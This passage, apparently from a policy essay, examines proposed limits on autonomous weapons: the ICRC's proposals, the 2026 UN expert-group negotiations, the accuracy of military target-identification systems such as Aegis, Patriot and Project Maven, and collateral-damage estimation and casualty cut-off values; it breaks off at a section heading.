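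In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also warns of dangers outside war. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might get them too.

The proposed wording covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that follows the description of an anti-personnel mine. It also covers any weapon whose target profile represents people. The rule depends on what triggers the weapon, so a munition that targets tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew. A drone that an operator steers onto a particular soldier would also remain legal, because it isn't autonomous.

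All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Applied to weapons of the kinds already discussed, the proposals give these results:

| Weapon and setting | Result under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles, on the open sea | Allowed, with supervision |
| Radar-hunting munition over an empty coast, for a short time | Allowed, with limits on area and strikes |
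| The same munition over a city | Not allowed, because civilians are present |
| Munition that hunts requisitioned lorries | Not allowed, because lorries are military only while an army uses them |
| Checkpoint gun or indoor drone that shoots people | Banned |

The condition that no civilians be present is the most demanding. Taken literally, it would prohibit using autonomous guns to defend a city against incoming missiles. A workable treaty would need an exception for that case.

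### Guns, armour and fences

The ICRC argues that its limits resemble what armed forces already do. Like the guns on ships, the active protection systems that destroy incoming rockets and shells on some armoured vehicles have a human supervisor. Many autonomous weapons stay fixed in one place, and armed forces sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out. The ICRC doesn't think these measures work equally well everywhere, but they show that armed forces can operate under limits.

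Supervision may contribute less to this record than it appears. Singapore's delegate told the expert group that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away. In that case the supervisor mainly switches the gun on in the right circumstances and switches it off after something has gone wrong. Bystanders are safe mainly because few other things look like a missile and the sea around the ship is empty. A vehicle in a street has no such space around it, so an interception could injure people nearby even if the system has picked the right target.

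The practice is also changing. The ICRC reports growing military interest in loitering munitions for attack, in swarms, and in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more settings. A military that wants those weapons may not see the rules for its ships' guns as a model for using them.

### What happened with mines

Mines have been subject to limits on their use for longer than any other autonomous weapon. In 1907 states agreed rules for naval contact mines, including requirements that mines become harmless once their users lost control of them. States restricted landmines in 1980, but soon judged the restrictions too weak. In 1996 they strengthened them with requirements for fencing and monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay live. In 1997 a large majority of states decided this was still not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC reports a vast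 decrease in mine victims since then.

This history supports the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people better than it supports use limits. A fence around a minefield protects civilians only while somebody maintains it, and armies move on. But the 1996 rules had little time to work before states agreed to the ban the following year. Mines are also the hardest case for limits on use because they can stay live for years with nobody watching, whereas a drone with a forty-minute battery has a time limit that nobody needs to enforce.

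States left anti-vehicle mines out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC wants rules on autonomous weapons to make a similar distinction between people and objects. A treaty can also limit numbers. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition from its ban if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition detects and engages a single object and has both self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

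### Objections to use limits

One objection is that armies will break the limits under pressure. Suppose a commander has confined her drones to two square kilometres, and a column three kilometres away is about to overrun her position. She could extend the search area with a few keystrokes. States can abandon bans too. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential enemies do, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the 1997 mine-ban treaty because of the threat from Russia.

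The objection applies to built-in rules as well, since a government that wants different software can order it. It is also a reason to expect physical limits, such as a small battery or a single warhead, to hold better than limits an operator types in. The ICRC responds by calling for early action, noting that the most successful bans, on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995, came before armies had used the weapons in battle. Those weapons may have been easy to give up, though, because they offered an army much less than a drone that can find soldiers after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

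Another objection is that the ban on targeting people could lead to more deaths. Wood's drone in the command centre would kill fewer civilians than the bomb, but the ICRC would forbid it, both because it targets people and because civilians are inside. The ban does less harm than this example suggests, because a soldier could fly the same drone and choose each target herself. It leads to more civilian deaths only when nobody can steer the drone, the remaining alternatives would kill more civilians, and the army attacks anyway. Such cases may become common where both sides jam radio links.

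The ICRC replies that weapons that target people would carry a significant risk of breaking the law in almost any realistic battle it can imagine. That risk depends on how well the software recognises civilians and signs of surrender. The software may improve, and a treaty would be slow to change in response. The ICRC's argument about police and criminals doesn't depend on the software, and better recognition might even make the weapons more attractive to both groups.

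Several governments object that existing law is enough. Israel said this to the expert group in September, and Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. The ICRC partly agrees, since it derives most of its limits from existing rules. Additional Protocol I requires its members to review the legality of every new weapon, and the ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already impose many of the limits. But it says states disagree about what the existing rules require.

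At the September session, governments disagreed about whether existing law requires a person to judge each attack. Israel's delegate said that the law does not require a human determination for each use of a weapon. Norway's delegate said that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and reassess when circumstances change. If governments can't agree on this, relying on existing law lets each of them follow its own reading. A treaty might not end the disagreement, because the same governments would have to write it.

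### The draft and the fight over its wording

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument.

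In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), the experts provisionally agreed that the weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with the law. Most of the measures they recommended to achieve this were limits on use. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. They should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

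An earlier version of the chair's draft included most of the limits on use that the ICRC had sought, but only as recommendations and without a ban on targeting people. By August 2026, the draft no longer restricted targets to military objects. The ICRC asked the experts to restore that restriction in a stricter form, allowing only objectives that are military by nature, and to add a ban on targeting people. It still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

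At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous human control of the weapon. Pakistan feared that separating "human" from "control" would lead readers to think a machine could control itself. The ICRC's delegate said that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack.

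Delegates also disagreed about how long control has to last. Under the chair's new wording, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use would be lawful. Pakistan objected that an honest forecast before launch would then satisfy the rule, whatever the weapon did afterwards. Ireland wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where there is no time to intervene. Norway answered that Ireland's wording required only that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon when the law requires one, not that they control it constantly.

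That reading is sensible, but it would rule out some weapons. A munition that nobody can contact after launch would be allowed only if the law never required a fresh judgement during its flight. That is plausible if the munition flies for ten minutes over open sea, but not if it flies for six hours over farmland.

Delegations also disagreed about how binding the use limits should be. Israel wanted states to apply the measures "where appropriate" and called them practical tools. Canada also denied that they were cumulative obligations. Pakistan didn't want states to pick and choose among them, and the ICRC called them a minimum. The chair's late draft had dropped the limit on the number of strikes, apparently because "scale of operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes was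 a very practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended. In the lorry example, this requirement would let somebody notice the first wrong strike before the munitions made many more.

The United States proposed its own wording, which other delegations described in their responses. One change would replace the chair's phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL" with "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". Britain said that this matched the Convention's preamble and covered all the relevant obligations, and Norway thought it meant much the same as the chair's version. Another change would have people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including steps they take before using the weapon. The United States also wanted users to weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available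 at the time. Israel supported this because it would base the assessment on what decision-makers actually knew.

The American approach, which resembles the Rendulic Rule, is a fair test of whether to blame a commander but a weaker limit on weapons. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander could meet a standard of care while using a weapon that nobody can stop.

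### What the experts adopted

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report kept a requirement for control and human judgement, measures for exercising them, and a requirement that people understand the weapons' anticipated effects. In his summary, he mentioned neither a ban on targeting people nor a restriction to objectives that are military by nature.

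Citing documents and three people familiar with the negotiations, The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced several safeguards out of a draft UN agreement (NV, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026). One required people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). Another required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, and diplomats deleted it in the last 15 hours of the talks (Yu, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, 2026). Austria's delegate publicly confirmed that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, but did not name the countries.

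The loss of the words "predictable and reliable" matters most for the ICRC's case, because a commander can't judge strikes in advance if the weapon is neither. The reported requirement for human review is harder to assess. If it meant that a person must approve every target, it would have ruled out autonomous weapons as the report describes them. The December draft had asked only for a human assessment of the legal obligations raised by how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

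The description of an autonomous weapon could also leave out some weapons that pick their own targets. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last evening that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses among targets of a general type is still covered. His explanation implies that a munition sent against one known tank platoon could fall outside the description, and so outside any limits attached to it, even if it picks the individual tanks.

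### The mandate of November 2026

Governments then met at the Convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

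The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law already governs the weapons. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate had argued that the weapons could reduce harm. He had also called human control important but said that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. Russia thus accepts the principle of control but rejects any common rule about area, duration or targets.

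Early on the last day, the conference was considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were removed within hours. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will not decide whether the instrument will be binding until it has been drafted.

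The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The deleted words "prohibitions and restrictions" describe the two parts of the ICRC's proposal. The experts may still write both into the instrument, but they don't have to. Turkey had already said on record that the September report creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

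Løvold expects that states which want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the Convention. States agreed the 1997 mine ban that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty made the same way could adopt the ICRC's limits in full, but it would bind only the states that joined.

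## Can machines identify lawful targets reliably?

Arkin's ethical governor relies on another part of the weapon to have identified the target correctly. Wood's commander has to know how often the drone will be wrong. Official inquiries have looked closely at identification accuracy in two air-defence systems, where people and software together shot down aircraft they should have spared.

### The airliner

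On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reported that the Aegis data tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor.

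A petty officer in the control room kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he considered reliable. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the most reasonable explanation was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was so sure he was watching an Iranian F-14 fighter that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. Arkin cites the case as an example of this effect.

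Software that took the altitude straight from the radar wouldn't have made that mistake, but with the same orders it might still have fired. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, it was flying towards the ship, and its pilot didn't answer radio warnings. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the report, thought the false altitude was unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal".

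Local directives were part of the problem because they required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", the opposite of the law's presumption in favour of civilians. Crist had the guidance corrected. A programmer who had coded the original directive into a machine would have built in the same assumption.

The F-14 label came from a single reading of a military identification code. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airport, and its range setting didn't follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Better automation could fix that fault. But Aegis wasn't designed to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and the chairman wrote that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The case is good evidence that people under pressure misread accurate measurements, but it provides little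 evidence about whether a machine could have identified the aircraft.

### The Patriot batteries

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the first mistake happened. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, although the known threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending to its base in Kuwait. Its friend-or-foe equipment, which should have answered a coded radio challenge, had a fault that the aircrew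 didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used, and its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Here the Patriot's software made the mistake and the crew let it through, as they had learned to do. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Several operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but its developers didn't fully fix the fault and the training didn't cover it. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because the causes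 went back to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The army's first remedy was less automation. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a July 2003 briefing recommended running the batteries manually and said exercises had already shown that the share of aircraft positively identified "remains too low". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also wanted more operator control. More control would help only if the operators had information the software lacked and enough time to use it, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had neither.

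Patriot's error rate depends on whether one counts mistakes per engagement or per friendly flight. American batteries fired in 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, for an error rate of 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was roughly one mistake for every 20,000 flights. This second rate is rough because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board points out that there were only nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each one, while the operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and the crews had shot down all of them and made the same two mistakes, 99.8% of engagements would have been correct.

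### Why the setting matters as much as the machine

The same arithmetic applies to a weapon that looks for fighters among civilians. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters. Its classifier, the part of the software that sorts people into groups, flags 95% of the fighters but also 5% of the civilians. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only about 28% of the people it flags are fighters.

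| Setting | Wrongly flags | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters | 5% of civilians | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| The same 1,000 people | 0.1% of civilians | 19 | about 1 | about 95% |
| 20 objects at sea, 18 of them warships | 5% of other objects | about 17 | 0.1 on average | about 99% |

An engineer could get from 28% to 95% by cutting the rate of false flags to a fiftieth of what it was. A commander could do better still with the original classifier by using it where almost everything in view is a target. In general, if a fraction *p* of the people or objects are targets, and the software flags a fraction *s* of the targets and a fraction *f* of everything else, the share of flags that are correct is:

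**p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

Half of the people in view would have to be fighters for 95% of the first classifier's flags to be correct. That might be true in a trench, but it's very unlikely in a market town.

This is one reason the record of existing autonomous weapons, which have mostly been used away from civilians, is a poor guide to new uses. A classifier with a near-perfect record at sea could still be wrong most of the time in a town.

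The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is nearly useless to a commander. The first classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 people, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 98%.

### What the armed forces have measured

Most of the published American figures come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in satellite pictures. All of them measure identification accuracy, and the early ones seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building a week into the first combat trials. Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book on the project in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that more than half of Maven's detections were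 wrong in its early use in Somalia. The two figures may describe different places. They could also both be true of the same software, if the first is the share of real objects it labelled correctly and the second is the share of its detections that were wrong.

Maven was useful even then. Kraus recounts a raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A tool that finds what people miss is worth having despite many false alarms when an analyst can look again, but an autonomous weapon would have fired at those false alarms.

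By 2024 the software had improved but was still much less accurate than people. Nordot, citing Bloomberg figures, reported in April that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that in Ukraine the algorithms also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off.

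*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a worse result from 2021. An experimental Air Force program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile seen from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it images of several missiles, taken by a different sensor from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", while its own confidence was 90%.

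That confidence matters more than the 25%. If Arkin's governor had used this program with a threshold of 0.90, it would have counted the target as "discriminated". Holding fire when in doubt protects civilians only if the software's confidence falls when conditions change, and this program's confidence didn't.

More varied training pictures would help, but the Air Force can't easily collect more pictures of Chinese missiles the way driverless-car researchers can collect pictures of pedestrians from every angle. It has begun to use artificial pictures, which may not look like what a sensor will record in war. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were left for use in Ukraine.

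ExecutiveGov reports that soldiers spent the week before Ivy Sting 2, a more recent army exercise, training the software on "hulks", old vehicles on the firing range, and that it then did well on single targets. Tests with several targets at once were still to come. The exercise shows that an army can adapt its software to a new place within a week, which is a real advance on the Air Force program, but not how the software would do on vehicles it hadn't seen. Training on hulks also teaches the software to treat a wreck as a tank, though in war a burnt-out tank is usually no longer worth attacking, and the people around it may be civilians looking for scrap.

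### Enemies who hide

An enemy will also deliberately try to fool the classifier. Camouflage that hides fighters from it would increase the share of its strikes that are mistakes. Suppose the 20 fighters in the example change their clothes and hide their rifles, so that the classifier catches only half of them. It still flags 49 civilians, so only 10 of the 59 people it flags are fighters, or 17%. If an army responded by making the classifier more sensitive, it would catch more fighters but probably flag more civilians too.

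An attacker who strikes a plywood decoy tank in an empty field wastes a munition and hurts nobody. If the enemy puts the decoy beside a farmhouse, the attacker may kill a family for no military gain, and any proportionality calculation that assumed a real tank will be wrong.

Electronic identification has the same weakness. The US Department of Defense inquiry into the Vincennes records that Iranian fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 sent no identification code all day. Its enclosures include a message about Iranian aircraft imitating American codes. So neither a missing code nor a friendly one could prove whether an aircraft was hostile. People face these tricks too, but a soldier who discovers that a tank is plywood can radio a warning to the rest of the company. A weapon already in the air needs a communications link or a program that can learn from the mistake, and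 the ICRC wants to ban weapons that keep learning after activation.

### Drones that guide themselves to the target

Some of Ukraine's attack drones carry software that steers them over the last stretch of the flight. Typically, the pilot flies the drone by radio and marks a vehicle on the video feed. The software then keeps the marked shape in view and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The long-range drones that strike Russian oil refineries also navigate by camera, comparing what it sees with stored terrain data, so they don't need satellite navigation. An unnamed source quoted by Nordot said in 2024 that these drones could hit targets "with meters of precision".

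The success rate of drone strikes on a refinery measures hit accuracy, because people chose the refinery in advance and it doesn't move. When a pilot marks a vehicle for a drone to follow, the drone's success rate likewise measures whether the software followed the right shape. The pilot is responsible for determining whether the vehicle is military. Such a drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic similarly called the weapons used in Ukraine "partially autonomous".

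Better steering can increase the harm from wrong identification. Suppose pilots send 100 drones at vehicles they have marked as military, but ten of the vehicles are civilian. If heavy jamming lets only 20 drones through, they hit 18 military vehicles and two civilian ones. If terminal guidance gets 80 through, they hit 72 and eight. The army hits four times as many military vehicles and kills four times as many civilians, while the proportion of mistakes stays the same. Guidance may still be better if the army would otherwise have sent 400 drones to hit the same 72 military vehicles, since those drones would also have hit eight civilian ones and left hundreds of failed drones across the countryside.

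Terminal guidance can also make its own identification errors. If the marked lorry drives behind a barn and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the second and strike a vehicle that nobody chose. Tests with a single lorry in an open field wouldn't reveal this problem.

### When a second look helps

Most of the military figures date from 2024 or earlier, and newer software may do better. A drone can also look at the same person many times before it fires, which a score for single pictures doesn't reflect.

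Whether more looks help depends on whether the classifier's mistakes are independent and how many flags the drone needs before it fires. Suppose the classifier in the town must flag a person on two separate passes. If its mistakes on the two passes were independent, it would flag only two or three civilians twice, along with 18 fighters, so 88% of those it flagged twice would be fighters. This large improvement would require no new technology. But if the classifier flags a man because his hoe looks like a rifle, it will probably flag him on the second pass too, and the second look adds almost nothing. If a single flag is enough to fire, more looks put more civilians at risk. With independent mistakes, seven daily passes would flag about 30% of the civilians at least once.

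### How well soldiers do

Soldiers' 84% on tanks is the most direct comparison in these figures, and it favours people. But the comparison is limited, because the soldiers were looking at pictures on a screen rather than at a street, and the figure doesn't show how often they mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank. In the example of the 1,000 people, the rate of that kind of mistake almost entirely determined the result.

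Members of the Maven team are more confident. Kraus reports that one member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The first claim may be right about that attack, but the second is false as a general rule, since the figures above show that Maven was worse than soldiers at recognising tanks, and much worse in snow.

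The base-rate arithmetic applies to soldiers too. A sentry who mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters would be wrong about most of the people he picked out in that town. But he can shout at someone, wait, or ask a colleague who knows the area, and each of these gives him information that looking again at the same picture would not. A machine could do some of this, but the drone in the example only watches.

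Having a soldier check the machine's proposed targets may not catch its mistakes. Kraus describes an officer agreeing with Maven's suggestions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." That speed could be reasonable if most of the suggestions were obviously right, but it could also reflect the trust that Hawley found among the Patriot crews. To find out, an army would have to add known mistakes to the list and count how many the officer rejected. A fair comparison of soldiers, machines and the two together would need the same scenes, the same time limit, and a count of the civilians each wrongly chose as targets.

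### A developer's refusal

In February 2026 reliability became the subject of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It said that frontier AI systems, the most capable models, "are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic thought these weapons might prove critical to national defence, so it didn't object to them in principle. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but said the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

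As a second reason, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that without proper oversight the weapons couldn't be relied on to show the critical judgement that trained troops show every day (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, he said that using current models this way would endanger both American troops and civilians.

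The department mostly answered a different question. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" but did want to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who handled the negotiations, said in SecurityWeek that he had raised the examples of a Chinese hypersonic missile and then a drone swarm, and that Anthropic had offered an exception for each. He said he had decided that exceptions didn't work because he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years.

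The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes Michael's one argument about performance, that a crew might have 90 seconds to respond to such a missile and a person might not be able to tell by eye what they were aiming at. He is probably right. He also called the risk low because the interception would happen in space, which is the favourable setting in the table, with few other objects nearby. His argument doesn't show that the same model could pick out fighters in a town. Targets in a drone swarm are harder to identify than the missile if friendly drones are flying through it, as the Patriot crews' experience with friendly aircraft suggests.

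Parnell's assurance also depends on what "human involvement" means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department's directive requires these weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which needn't mean manual control. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January memo on AI apparently dropped that requirement. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the department's terms.

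Anthropic knows its own models better than outsiders do, and it was turning down a powerful customer, so its warning deserves some weight. But the warning was about general models in early 2026, and it doesn't apply to a ship's gun that recognises missiles by their speed and course. For newer models, and for programs trained on a single kind of target, the department would need to measure how often they wrongly flag something as a target in the places where it plans to use them.

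## Can proportionality be calculated?

An autonomous weapon that identified every target correctly could still break the proportionality rule by killing too many nearby civilians. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who called the comparison of civilian casualties with military advantage "an art, not science". Armed forces nonetheless routinely calculate one side of this comparison by estimating how many civilians a strike will kill.

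### From the target to the casualty estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method. An analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, and stops if nobody has. She then marks the target's outline and measures a distance around it that depends on the weapon. If no home, school or other civilian object lies within that distance, the result is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the result is "high" and she moves to the next of five levels, where better data or restrictions on the attack shrink the danger area.

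| Level | What the analyst uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | One distance that covers almost any conventional American weapon |
| 2 | A distance for precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | A distance for the particular weapon and fuse |
| 4 | A shorter distance, usually because the warhead will explode underground or inside the target building |
| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties |

For the first three levels, the distance is set so that a person standing in the open in a summer uniform would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, neighbouring buildings must suffer less than 1% structural damage from the blast. According to the instruction, nobody had worked out the effects of flying debris, although forces in the field had found it a significant danger.

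Level 5 estimates casualties among people who remain in the danger area despite the earlier steps. The analyst essentially multiplies the affected floor area by the number of people expected in that type of building at that time of day, and then by a casualty factor for the weapon. If surveillance shows how many people are actually there, she can use that number instead. The French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) describes a similar estimate as a tool to support decisions rather than a "restrictive framework".

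The American estimate assumes that weapons work as designed. It doesn't count pedestrians and passing cars that nobody could have predicted, or secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. In March 2017 American forces bombed two snipers in a building in western Mosul. According to Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

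According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. In those cases a good casualty estimate doesn't help much, because the analyst has counted the civilians near the target without realising that the target is a civilian too.

An autonomous weapon poses a further problem because the analyst needs to know where the explosion will be. The method's approach to moving vehicles partly solves this. The analyst can measure the distance outwards from each building along the likely route. The result stays low as long as the vehicle is outside all these areas when the weapon explodes. A munition could carry the same map, which would protect people in known buildings but not a family walking along the road.

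The method would not apply to Wood's drone, which shoots people inside a command centre. The instruction requires no estimate for guns of that size, because the danger comes from where the bullets go, not from an explosion.

### Ten people and a cut-off of five

A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which commanders seek higher approval for a strike or refuse it. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former official describes the value as a way to decide which level of commander must approve a strike. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike with an estimate above the cut-off was classed as "5-High" and went to a special review of sensitive targets.

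Suppose each of ten people has a 30% chance of being in a building, and bombing it would kill everyone inside. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.3 = 3. With a cut-off of five, the local commander may approve the strike if she also judges it proportionate. By evening each person's chance of being there has risen to 60%, so the expected number of deaths is six and the strike cannot go ahead unless someone more senior approves it.

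An average can hide very different risks:

| Chance that each person is inside | Expected deaths | Under a cut-off of five | Chance of more than five deaths, if people come and go separately | The same chance, if they are a family who go out together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | Permitted | About 5% | 30% |
| 60% | 6 | Stopped | About 63% | 60% |

If the ten are a family, the permitted strike will kill either nobody or all ten, but never three. A more careful rule would also limit the chance of a very bad result.

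The result in the example depends on the occupancy figure, which may be little better than a guess. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures. He later worked with an American university on using mobile-phone data to see when people were in an area. Machines could improve this estimate considerably. A drone watching the door all day would provide more information than an old census, though it might miss people who never came out.

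### Cut-off values in past wars

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces the cut-off values to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American campaign in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because there were four unidentified people around him. Gersten was sure that they were bodyguards. He told Defense Daily that US Central Command held a conference some months later to agree numbers in advance, so that lawyers would stop second-guessing commanders. A commander with a limit of six could then fire if four people were in view.

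| Campaign or target | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Afghanistan, 2008, strikes in towns | 35 |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| Most ISIS targets, for much of the campaign under President Obama | 0 |

The figure for Afghanistan comes from Drinkall, who cites earlier reporting that strikes at that level needed approval from as high as the defense secretary. The others come from Defense Daily, which says the rules for strikes against ISIS loosened at the end of 2016. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) had already reported a higher tolerance that April.

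A strike could meet a limit of zero and still kill a civilian, because a "low" result left some risk of serious wounds and did not account for unpredictable passers-by. Military Times therefore overstated what the method could guarantee when it explained a value of zero as "no chance of civilians being killed".

The limit was also easier to exceed than it sounds. Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against ISIS, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a value of 15. Austin told him to do what he thought best, "100 times out of 100". The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman said this was because it had found them neither effective nor useful. The Pentagon kept the casualty estimate, and an August 2026 Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus still lists a worksheet for it.

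An autonomous weapon out of radio contact could not get a general's approval for a strike above the cut-off. If its software blocked every such strike, the cut-off would be a firmer limit for the weapon than it was for Gersten.

### The rate that no data supply

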